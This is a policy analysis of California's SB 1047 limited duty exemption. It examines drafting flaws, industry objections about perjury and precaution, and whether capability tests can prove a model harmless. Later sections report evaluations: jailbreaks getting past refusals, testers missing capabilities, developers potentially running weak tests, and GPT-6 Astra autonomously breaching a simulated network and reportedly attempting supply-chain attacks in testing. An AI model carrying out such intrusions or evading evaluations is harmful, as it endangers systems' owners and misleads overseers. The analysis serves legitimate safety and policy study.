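Suppose a developer has tested its model thoroughly and estimates a 2 percent chance remains that the model is too close to hazardous. Under the old wording, a critic could say that 2 percent is still a possibility, so the developer had not excluded it. The developer would answer that it had *reasonably* excluded it, and a court would have had to decide whether "reasonably" allowed for a 2 percent chance.

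Under the California Legislature's June wording, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", so a small remaining doubt was no longer enough to defeat a developer's claim to the exemption. But the definition did not specify how much doubt was too much. A developer that was 90 percent confident could not have known whether it was confident enough.

The change therefore ruled out the strictest reading of the old test, but it may not have lowered the standard a court would have applied. Wiener had never presented the bill as demanding certainty. At the 23 April hearing, when the bill still had the old wording, he told senators that "you can't reduce risk to zero", according to CalMatters. He was describing the bill's safety measures in general, not the exemption, but the June definition is consistent with that view.

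The bill had used the phrase "reasonable assurance" since February. It required a developer without an exemption to have a protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms. The June amendments applied the same standard to the exemption.

One argument for keeping the exemption's standard higher was that a developer under the full duties had security measures and a shutdown capability to fall back on if its judgement was wrong, while one with a pre-training exemption might have had neither. But the exemption already required a margin for safety, which was probably a better way to add caution than stricter wording. A developer could at least state the margin in terms of test results, whereas "exclude the possibility" gave testers no clear target.

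The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had also warned that developers might struggle to interpret the bill's standards because so many of them used the word "reasonable." The amendments did little to address this concern. The new test replaced "reasonably" with "reasonable" and defined the resulting phrase only by what it did not mean.

### The circular definition of hazardous capability

Until June, a capability was hazardous if it could enable a critical harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult "without access to a covered model". As large models became common, an ordinary coding assistant might have counted as hazardous under that wording. If most programming tools came to depend on covered models, programmers without access to any covered model would lose those tools, and a major cyberattack would be harder to carry out.

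Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had proposed changing which models the definition of hazardous capability used for comparison. The 5 June text did so by specifying a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". The comparison would now assume that harmless coding assistants were available, so their usefulness would no longer count against a new model. This helped developers because fewer capabilities would be considered hazardous.

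But it also made the two definitions depend on each other, which produced the circle already seen with Developer A's model.

The problem is worse with several models than with one. Suppose that two companies have the only covered models, and that either model could help someone to build the same biological weapon. There are three possibilities:

- If both models qualify, people in the comparison world have both of them. Neither adds anything, so neither is hazardous, and both qualify.
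- If neither qualifies, people in that world have neither of them. Both are hazardous, and neither qualifies.
- If only one qualifies, people in that world already have its help. The other model adds nothing, so it must qualify as well, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The first two answers both fit the definition, and nothing in the wording favours the second. The same reasoning applies to any number of models, so a literal reading would have let every covered model qualify, however dangerous. This is an inference from the wording, and a court would almost certainly have rejected a reading that defeated the bill's purpose.

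The definition could have kept the amendment's benefit without being circular by counting only models that had qualified for the exemption before the developer made its own determination. The first developer would then have compared its model against a world that had only noncovered models, and each later developer would have added the already exempt models to that baseline.

### The missing benchmarks

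The other fault was that the pre-training comparison still referred to benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)" after the drafters deleted the performance test from that subdivision on 5 June.

This looks like an oversight, because the drafters corrected a related provision. The Frontier Model Division was originally to issue guidance on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for deciding which models the bill covered. The June text changed that phrase to "information", presumably because benchmarks no longer affected coverage. It kept the original phrase for guidance on exemptions, which suggests that the drafters still expected developers to use benchmarks there. The drafters could have fixed the problem by moving the deleted description, "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models, into the exemption.

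The industry coalition had found the performance test too uncertain, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed changes to the bill's treatment of benchmarks and derivative models. In *Thoughts on SB 1047*, he wrote that the bill aimed to place requirements only on models that could cause massive harm, and acknowledged that targeting them precisely was difficult.

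The 5 June text made changes on both points Greenblatt had raised. It deleted the performance test and introduced the 25 percent threshold for fine-tuning. It also required developers who let others fine-tune their models to give those users enough information to tell whether they had crossed the threshold. Many people had asked for clearer rules, so it is hard to attribute these changes to any one of them.

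## What industry objected to, and how far the text bears it out

Industry groups attacked the exemption as one of the bill's worst features, even though it relieved developers of duties. Wiener kept amending the bill while they wrote, so an objection that was accurate for one version could be wrong about the next. In an open letter of 20 May, when the exemption was still in the bill, Wiener (2024) wrote that critics had raised some thoughtful concerns and had also spread some inaccurate claims, and he invited them to help improve the text. The industry groups' objections to the exemption included many of each.

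### The catch-22

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that the exemption was circular. If developers must establish that a model is harmless before training it, they can never start, because they can't tell what a model is capable of until they have trained and tested it. The coalition wrote that the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

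The circle closes only if three things are true:

- a developer has to test a model to claim the exemption;
- a developer has to train a model to test it;
- a developer has to claim the exemption to train a model.

A model must be trained before it can be tested, but the 5 June text let a developer claim the exemption before training by comparing the planned model with an existing one, without testing the planned model. A developer could also train without an exemption, under the full duties, and claim one afterwards. Those duties applied "until that covered model is the subject of a limited duty exemption", so the drafters must have expected some models to start training without one.

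The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes the coalition's complaint as it stood in April, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes it as it stood in June. The coalition knew that the text had changed, because by June it had updated the exemption's name and added the new standard of reasonable assurance. It still told legislators that a developer could not train a model until it had made the determination, although the bill by then provided only that a developer "may" make one. The argument was therefore weaker than in April, when the Senate committee's staff had already answered it.

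Other critics also mistook an option for a requirement. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* that developers would have to certify before training that their models would not provide hazardous capabilities. Chamber of Progress objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would have to certify safety before they began testing. Chris Lengerich, founder of the group Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law for *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that developers could not possibly account for a model's hazards before training it.

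The text supports a narrower complaint, that the company with the most capable model could not have claimed the exemption before training because there would have been no stronger exempt model to compare it with. When the law first took effect, no covered model would have been exempt, so only noncovered models would have been available for comparison. The first exemption would almost certainly have gone to a company that had already trained its model under the full duties.

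Those duties also required a frontier developer that declined the exemption to make a forecast about a model that did not exist yet. Before training, its protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms.

The word "or" determines how hard this forecast was. A company that doesn't know whether its next model will be able to help someone make a pathogen can still plan to keep the model on secured servers, let only vetted staff use it, and release it only if it passes certain tests. That plan gives assurance about the safeguards without requiring the company to know what the model will be able to do. The plan would fail mainly if harm came before the tests, for example because someone stole the weights or the model acted on its own during training.

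A company that wanted to publish its weights could have followed the same plan until the day of publication. After that, it could not have kept the safeguards in place, because anyone who downloads a model can remove them. It would have needed to be confident that the model itself was harmless, even after others had modified it. The full duties were therefore harder to meet for open models than for closed ones, a difference that the Chamber's argument about training does not address.

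The protocol also had to name, before training, the tests and results that would later justify an exemption. If no such tests existed, a developer could still train its model but might never qualify for the exemption. This lack of evidence would have been a problem even if the bill had never mentioned a determination before training. The Assembly committee nevertheless relied on the catch-22 argument when it removed the exemption.

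### Whether developers could go to jail for a mistake

Y Combinator, a San Francisco company that funds and advises start-ups, objected to the penalty of perjury. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* reports that roughly 140 AI start-ups signed Y Combinator's letter, which claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Andreessen Horowitz wrote that developers could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the Frontier Model Division. Chamber of Progress correctly added that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

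Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, and that honest mistakes and wrong predictions about a model do not count. He compared the certificates to driver's licence applications and tax returns, which people also sign under penalty of perjury. His letter is dated 1 July, eleven days after the exemption was dropped, so he was defending the certificates that remained. Perjury would also have applied to a false exemption certificate.

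Wiener was mostly right about the law on perjury. Brookings notes in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) that a conviction in California requires that the defendant willfully stated as true something they knew was false. In its 2 August reply to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz accepted that he was "generally correct" but argued that the precise standard was willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act, together with knowledge of the facts in question. A developer that believed its mistaken forecast would not be guilty under either description.

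Section 125 of California's Penal Code gives developers more reason for concern than Wiener suggested. It treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. A developer that swore without qualification that its untrained model would be harmless would be swearing to something it could not know. But under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant who believed the statement was true is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. A careful developer could also have qualified its statement by giving its reasons and doubts.

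A developer filing a certificate before training had to swear to its determination and specify "the basis" for it. Suppose a company swears that it expects its model to score below a named rival on every benchmark, because it is using half the compute and an older design, and the model then beats the rival. The company has not lied, because the certificate accurately described its expectation. It would have committed perjury if its own forecasts had predicted that the model would win and it had left them out and sworn the opposite, but few people would object to punishing that.

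Under the separate rule on good-faith errors, a developer that missed the 30-day deadline could lose its protection from civil liability, but the delay would not make a certificate submitted in good faith knowingly false.

Critics had a better case against the certificates filed after training. The developer had to certify that it had complied with the whole section, and many of the duties in that section depended on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a commentary by the education company DeepLearning.AI on a later version of the bill, asks how developers can swear that they meet a requirement when leading researchers disagree about what it means. An honest officer would still have a defence. But at most large companies, an engineer has at some point warned by email that a test was too weak, and a prosecutor could use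 that email to argue that the officer who signed the certificate knew the developer had not complied.

Andreessen Horowitz developed this objection most fully, though it was writing about the annual compliance certificate. It argued that officers would have to decide which risks to mention and how to describe them, and could face charges if they left out a dire but unlikely one. It expected their lawyers to tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates long and uninformative. The firm also argued that large companies have plenty of lawyers, while start-ups would have to pay for outside ones. It added that, as far as it knew, no government had ever made software developers swear to the risks of a product before selling it. Wiener's comparison with tax returns does not fully answer that point, because a tax return mostly reports what has already happened, while an exemption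 claimed before training rested on a prediction.

Listing every risk would have been a poor defence for a developer that wanted the exemption, because each risk would have weakened its claim. A nervous officer might have preferred not to claim the exemption, but a developer without one had to file a sworn certificate every year. For a model kept in use for five years, that would have meant signing about five certificates, compared with one with the exemption. Anyone who mainly feared perjury therefore had a reason to want the exemption, if the facts supported it.

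Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, gave an example in an *Orange County Register* article that Chamber of Progress quotes. In it, a skilled hacker with poor English wants to break into a wastewater plant. He writes the malicious code himself and asks a chatbot only for a professional-sounding email to trick the staff. The chatbot's developer can't know what the email is for, but Ball thought the developer might still face a perjury investigation. He compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

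The exemption's text would have protected the developer in this case in several ways. A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, and smaller models can write polite emails. The attack would also have to be capable of causing at least $500 million of damage or comparably severe harm. Even then, the developer would have committed perjury only if it had lied in its certificate, as Ford would if it swore to the state that a Mustang could not exceed 60 miles per hour while knowing that it could. Ball's example is more persuasive against the bill's duty to prevent misuse, because a developer often can't tell a harmful request from an innocent one.

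Ball wrote that developers might be "investigated", and an investigation can do damage without a conviction. According to Brookings, prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win even fewer convictions, because intent is hard to prove. This is less reassuring for an unpopular developer than for the average one, since prosecutors have wide discretion about when to use a law they seldom use. Brookings reports that some people worried about an ambitious prosecutor for this reason. Only the Attorney General could sue for civil penalties under the bill, but perjury is an ordinary crime that any of California's 58 elected district attorneys can charge.

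One piece of official evidence gave the critics some support. *Block SB 1047*, an opponent's post, cites a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that counties would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on extra incarceration because the bill expanded felony perjury. The committee evidently thought convictions were possible, but its estimate does not show whether honest mistakes would lead to them, which was the point in dispute.

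Y Combinator's claim about jail was false as worded. The concern about selective prosecution was reasonable but modest. Civil penalties for false statements could have addressed it without changing the exemption, and Wiener adopted them in August.

### Whether developers had to guarantee safety

In June a group of think tanks and individuals attacked the exemption in the first point of a joint letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* and the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024). They called the exemption a codified form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should have to show that something is safe before they do it. They wrote that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused for various harmful purposes", even before training, which they considered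 impractical because a general-purpose model has countless uses.

The precautionary part of the bill was its default rule, which imposed the full duties on every covered model until its developer showed that the model was harmless. The exemption released developers from that rule. Ball had earlier criticized the exemption determination as precautionary, and the letter repeated the mistake. A developer that could not give the required assurance did not get the exemption, but it could still train its model.

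The letter was also wrong to use the word "guarantee". It describes covered models as costing more than $100 million, so its signatories were writing about the 5 June text, which required only reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty. Their objection would have been stronger in May, when a developer still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability.

Chamber of Progress reached a similar result by shortening a quotation. It told readers that developers must affirm that a model "does not have a hazardous capability" and will not come close to having one. In the bill, those words follow "can provide reasonable assurance that", which Chamber of Progress left out. Under the full wording, the developer states how confident it is, so a small remaining doubt does not make the statement false.

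Brookings finds the same misreading in the wider debate over the bill. While the bill still used the standard of reasonable assurance, researchers at the California Institute of Technology who opposed it called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings thinks such claims probably helped get the standard replaced in August.

Even on a correct reading, the standard was demanding. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. The bill's definition did not mention that usage, but a court might have borrowed it. A developer also needed assurance about all four kinds of critical harm at once. If it was 97 percent confident about each, and its doubts were independent, it would have been only about 89 percent confident (0.97^4) that the model had no hazardous capability.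 Since the bill set no minimum level of confidence, a cautious lawyer might have advised a client with 89 percent confidence not to claim the exemption.

Chamber of Progress also complained that the certificate covered harms caused by any user of any app built on the model, and that developers would have to imagine every conceivable misuse. This was partly right, since the developer had to allow for other people's modifications. But it did not have to consider misuses such as fraud, harassment or ordinary malware unless they reached the scale of the listed catastrophes.

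Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI organisations fast.ai and Answer.AI, objected that AI models are general-purpose tools that people can use for good or ill. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps the people who repair power-grid systems as well as those who attack them. The exemption depended on whether a model *could* enable a critical harm, regardless of any harms it might prevent, so a model that stopped ten attacks for every one it helped with would not have qualified.

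Howard's objection describes the exemption accurately, but it doesn't show that the exemption was a mistake. The exemption was meant to identify models that needed no safeguards, and a model that can help attack a power grid needs some, however useful it is to defenders. Under the full duties, a developer could still release such a model if reasonable safeguards reduced the risk enough. That later decision was the right place to weigh benefits against dangers, and the text could have said more clearly that benefits counted there.

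### Whether the exemption favoured the largest companies

Critics also argued that the bill would protect the leading AI companies from competition, because heavy duties would discourage new companies from training their own models. Chamber of Progress told both legislative committees that the bill gave "special treatment" to the largest companies' models and the derivative models built on them. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff recorded Wiener's reply that the duties would apply to only "a very small handful" of developers, and that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties.

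The special treatment applied to derivative models, whoever built them. OpenAI and Google would have had the full duties for each new covered model they trained from scratch, just as a newcomer would. A start-up that lightly fine-tuned one of their models would have had almost none. Chamber of Progress was right that this gave start-ups a reason to build on an existing model instead of training their own. That might have increased the leading companies' influence, but they would also have carried the legal responsibility for the fine-tuned models.

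The definition of a derivative model did contain a loophole. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, even if it belonged to the original developer. A company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and argued that the copies were free of most duties. Any developer, large or small, could have tried this, and the loophole was separate from the limited duty exemption.

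The exemption mostly favoured companies behind the frontier because, as *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains, they could rely on a stronger company's exemption. They needed only a comparison and a certificate, while the stronger company had to pay for security, a protocol and tests.

The exemption mattered because compliance costs tend to be partly fixed. If the full duties cost $5 million per model, whatever its size (an invented figure), they would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 5 percent to that of a $100 million run. An exemption claimed before training would have spared the smaller company nearly all of that cost.

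This advantage was limited because the ceiling for the exemption depended on danger and would not have risen just because the leading models improved. On the scale used earlier, only models scoring below 65 could qualify (80, less 10 for modifications and 5 for the safety margin). Once the leading models scored 90, a company planning a model at 70 would have been far behind them and still unable to claim the exemption.

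A newcomer also had to know which models were exempt. The bill did not require the Frontier Model Division to publish a list, so a newcomer might have had to ask a rival whether its model had qualified, and the rival would have had little reason to help. A public register would have solved this at almost no cost.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, objected to another provision, the performance clause that was part of the definition of a covered model until 5 June. He thought it would stop newcomers from gaining an advantage by training more efficiently. If a small company matched a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the compute, the clause would impose the same duties on the company. The exemption would have been little help, because matching an exempt model was not enough to qualify.

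Chilson was right about the effect, but it was justified, because a model that is cheaper to train is no less dangerous than another that can do the same things. His charge that the clause protected large companies would be more convincing if the clause had only raised rivals' costs. In any case, once the clause was gone, an efficient newcomer could stay below the thresholds and have no duties under the bill.

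Andreessen Horowitz still maintained in August that the bill would burden start-ups, because several that it had funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, not the money a company had raised. A start-up that raised $150 million and spent $50 million on each of three models would not have trained a covered model. One that spent $110 million on computing for a single model would have, and it could reasonably complain that it was much smaller than Google. The exemption would have been most valuable to that company, as long as its model was weaker than an exempt one.

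The coalition letter also objected that, because computing gets cheaper, one company could train a model above the cost threshold and face regulation "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape it. The arithmetic supports this objection. A model that takes 1.1 × 10^26 operations costs $110 million when a dollar buys 10^18 operations, so the bill covers it. If the price of an operation then falls by 10 percent, an identical model costs $99 million and the bill does not cover it. This rule favours latecomers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill protected incumbents. It is also a reason to keep an exemption, the only provision that could have released the first company from most of its duties if its model turned out to be harmless.

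## Whether testing could show that a model lacked dangerous capabilities

An exemption for harmless models is useful only if developers can show that their models are harmless. For a finished model, the California Legislature's 5 June text required them to show this with capability tests that allowed for later modifications and a margin for safety. In effect, a developer qualified if capable people had tried to make its model dangerous and failed.

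### Why a failed attempt proves less than a successful one

If testers ask a model to plan an attack on a power grid and it produces a workable plan, they know it has that ability. If it produces nonsense, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the request badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports on safety tests of an AI agent that can browse the web and run code, describes test results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". More prompting, fine-tuning or running time might have revealed more capabilities.

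Something like this happened during those tests, when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was asking the agent laboratory questions. The agent apparently stopped carrying out long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. On those questions it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. If SecureBio had not noticed the change, the scores would have looked like evidence that the new agent knew less biology than o3.

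A simple calculation shows how much less a failure proves. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance, before any testing, that a model has a hazardous capability. Testers find the capability 70 percent of the time when it exists, and wrongly report it 2 percent of the time when it doesn't. (All three figures are invented.) If they report the capability, the chance that the model has it rises to about 90 percent. If they find nothing, it falls to about 7 percent:

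0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.07.

A second round of testing would reduce this figure from 7 percent to about 2 percent if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first round. If the second team used the same methods and missed the same things, the figure would not change.

The 70 percent detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Testers need dangerous models to measure how often a test catches them, and in 2024 nobody knew of a model that met the bill's definition.

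Tests can also miss a dangerous capability if they include too few attempts. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts has about a 78 percent chance of failing 12 times in a row (0.98^12), but someone who makes 200 attempts has about a 98 percent chance of at least one success. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 12 failures in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22 percent.

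OpenAI estimated its margins of error by repeatedly resampling the model's results, and warned that this method can understate uncertainty when the pass rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. A developer seeking the exemption would have hoped for the model to fail every attempt. In that case, every resample contains only failures, and the calculated margin of error is zero.

Failure on an easy test is much better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In OpenAI's July 2025 tests, no model could complete a simulated break-in at a small online retailer, alone or with a rough plan. The models succeeded only when testers gave them part of the solution code. A model that needs that much help with a simple attack is unlikely to manage a hard one unaided. The bill's margin for safety called for this kind of result, which shows how far a model is from being dangerous.

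### Modifications that nobody has made yet

The developer also had to allow for what other people might do to the model later. The bill defined a post-training modification as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means", with no limit on its cost or how far in the future it might happen.

Some critics thought that no model could pass such a test. Nick Moran gave the example of a developer that leaves all chemistry out of its model, which someone else then trains on chemical weapons manuals. He compared the rule to a ban on selling blank books. Mowshowitz, whose proposal had influenced the definition of hazardous capability, replied that writing a dangerous book accounts for most of its cost, while the fine-tuning in Moran's example would cost very little. He accepted the comparison only where the extra training cost about as much as the original training.

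The bill treated a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original compute as a new model. A court could have inferred from this rule that the original developer only had to consider smaller modifications, but the definition of post-training modification did not mention the 25 percent threshold.

Even with that limit, the clause would have been very demanding. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, it allowed fine-tuning with about five times the compute that the Assembly committee thought had been used to train the leading models of early 2024. That would have been enough to retrain a giant weather model as a powerful chatbot, although the weather model would have contributed almost nothing to the result. Testing such a modification directly would also have cost up to $37.5 million for a model that used $150 million of compute.

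Greenblatt, who had proposed the 25 percent line for derivative models, wanted the same line to apply here. He also suggested that developers consider only methods that someone might invent within the next two years. If necessary, he would have accepted a limit of 2 percent of the original compute and the best existing methods. On the $150 million model, that would have cut the maximum cost of the experiment to $3 million. He thought a developer who could rule out danger at 2 percent could usually rule it out at 25 percent.

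Limits on compute would not have solved the problem of combined models. The bill counted combining a model with other software as a modification, and Charles Foster, another critic of the clause, pointed out that the other software might be a dangerous model. If one company released a harmless model and a second released a hazardous one, a third party could join the two using little compute. The combination would be hazardous, and on a literal reading of the bill, the first company's model would be too.

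Mowshowitz expected his change to the definition of hazardous capability to solve this, because the attacker could have used another harmless model. Foster thought that repairing the definition case by case would leave other gaps. He preferred a duty to ensure that releasing a model did not make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. That would have excused the first company, since its model added nothing that mattered. It would also have made the testers' task clearer, because they could compare what attackers achieved with and without the model.

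### What people concerned about AI risk expected

People concerned about catastrophic risk disagreed about whether developers could produce evidence that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt expected exemptions to be common. He thought the next generation of models above the compute threshold, such as the then-unreleased GPT-5, probably wouldn't have hazardous capabilities, and that the bill should not burden them.

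He supported the bill, but wrote that he would oppose it if he believed exemptions would be successfully challenged even when developers could rule out hazardous capabilities fairly well, as he thought they could for GPT-4. He also thought both sides should want better capability testing, because it would let regulators leave more harmless models alone.

Greenblatt also drafted a narrower list of hazardous capabilities, under which a capability would count if there was more than a 10 percent chance that the model had it. The hypothetical model with a 7 percent chance of being hazardous after a test found nothing would qualify for the exemption under this rule. The bill required "reasonable assurance" without giving a figure, so the model's developer could not be sure whether it qualified.

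Mowshowitz thought he could already give reasonable assurance that every publicly available model, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, lacked hazardous capabilities. For the next generation, he would have relied on companies' own procedures and on outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He insisted that the evaluators test versions without working safeguards, since attackers would get around the safeguards. He expected assurance to become impossible for some later, more capable models, and thought developers should then release those models differently.

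Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought no developer could promise in good faith that its safety protocol would work, partly because nobody knew how to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. She thought legislators should either abandon the bill or ban the training of covered models. Mowshowitz agreed that jailbreaks were an unsolved problem but thought she was reading the standard more strictly than a court would.

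Taylor's point about jailbreaks applies more to the full duties than to the exemption, because a developer under the full duties that relied on safeguards to prevent harm had to show that they would withstand jailbreaks. Testers could switch the safeguards off when assessing a model for the exemption, since the developer had to show that the model was harmless without them.

Safeguards have since improved but still fail. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also monitors conversations and places tighter limits on accounts it considers risky.

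### Developers testing their own models

Developers usually want their models to score well on tests, but one seeking the exemption would have wanted low scores on the dangerous tasks. Low scores are easier to produce than high ones, because the developer could have hired less skilled testers, given them less time or chosen harder questions.

A model's score depends heavily on which tasks the test includes. When OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges in 2025 to reflect newer competitions and remove trivial tasks, models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower on the new set. OpenAI had good reasons for the change and re-ran its older models for comparison. But if a developer had promised in its protocol to claim the exemption only below a certain score, a similar change would have made the exemption much easier to claim.

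Greenblatt worried that developers might run poor evaluations, claim exemptions and get away with it. He also worried that officials might enforce the bill far more strictly than its drafters intended.

Among safety organisations, the Future of Life Institute objected most clearly to self-certification when it asked for audits. No safety organisation appears to have asked the legislature to abolish the exemption on this ground.

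Under the 5 June text, the developer could choose the third-party experts who took part in the testing, and nobody else had a right of access to the model. Unless the developer published the weights, other researchers could not have repeated the tests, however detailed the protocol was.

Compulsory audits would have dealt with much of this problem. The California Assembly committee added an audit requirement, effective from 2028, in the same amendments that removed the exemption. As a result, no version of the bill included both the exemption and an outside check on the evidence for it.

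### How later models would have fared

SB 1047 never became law, and none of the companies or testers discussed below measured a model against it. Any conclusion about whether a model would have qualified for the exemption is therefore an inference from their published results, and assumes that the model was large enough for the bill to cover.

#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a policy in 2025 that resembled the exemption in that uncertainty about a model's capabilities led to more safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

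Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stronger protections. Anthropic applied them to its next release, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, although it said it had not determined whether that model required them. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the company could not rule out the need for them.

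Anthropic's tests couldn't settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold. A developer in that position could not have sworn that it had reasonable assurance that the model was harmless, so Opus 4 would not have qualified for the exemption. But Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of protection above the one it applied, so its tests could still show that Opus 4 lacked more extreme capabilities.

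Anthropic's concern in this decision was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the bill also covered cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Their baselines also differed. Anthropic designed the new safeguards to stop help beyond what people could already do without large language models, whereas the bill's baseline included access to smaller models and exempt ones. If a smaller model could provide the same help with a weapon, that help might have concerned Anthropic without counting as a hazardous capability under the bill.

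#### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which triggered extra safeguards. The threshold for "High" was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but its earlier models were already close to the threshold and the agent was somewhat better. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

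The test results did not point clearly in either direction:

| Biological test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments | No better than earlier models, but above the human average | Human average: 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory procedures | Best of the models, but below the experts | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% |
| Questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | Above most experts, but below their consensus | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% |
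| 10 hard questions that require searching the literature | 4 correct | Average for o3: 1.5 correct |

The last result somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. It still suggests that search tools can improve a model's performance on biology. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the agent better than o3 on tasks where searching helped a lot, and about as good where it helped little. Developers had to allow for post-training modifications, including access to tools, so a test of o3 without tools would have been a poor basis for an exemption.

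OpenAI also gave seven biosecurity experts a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. The experts thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could set a partly trained person back by months.

These findings matter more under the bill than under OpenAI's threshold, which concerned help to novices. The bill's test was whether *anyone* could use the model to cause mass casualties in a way that would otherwise be significantly more difficult. A model that helped only trained virologists could have been hazardous under the bill while staying below OpenAI's threshold. It is less clear that the agent made a weapon *significantly* easier for them to produce, since saving an expert a few days of reading may not be enough. But the developer had the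 burden of proof, and OpenAI's doubts would probably have prevented it from claiming the exemption.

OpenAI made the same precautionary decision, in almost the same words, about the reasoning version of GPT-5, which Greenblatt had used as his example of a model that probably would not be hazardous. He may have been right about what it could do, but the exemption required the developer to rule out the danger, and OpenAI did not feel able to do so.

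#### GPT-6 Astra

The evidence on cyberattacks became much stronger in 2026. In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach this level.

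*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular in September, reports an average success rate of 100 percent in simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published a harder test on 1 December. Its staff built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately leaving a way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Security specialists reviewed the design, and the aim was to find out whether models could discover and exploit a route on their own (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

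GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

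The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

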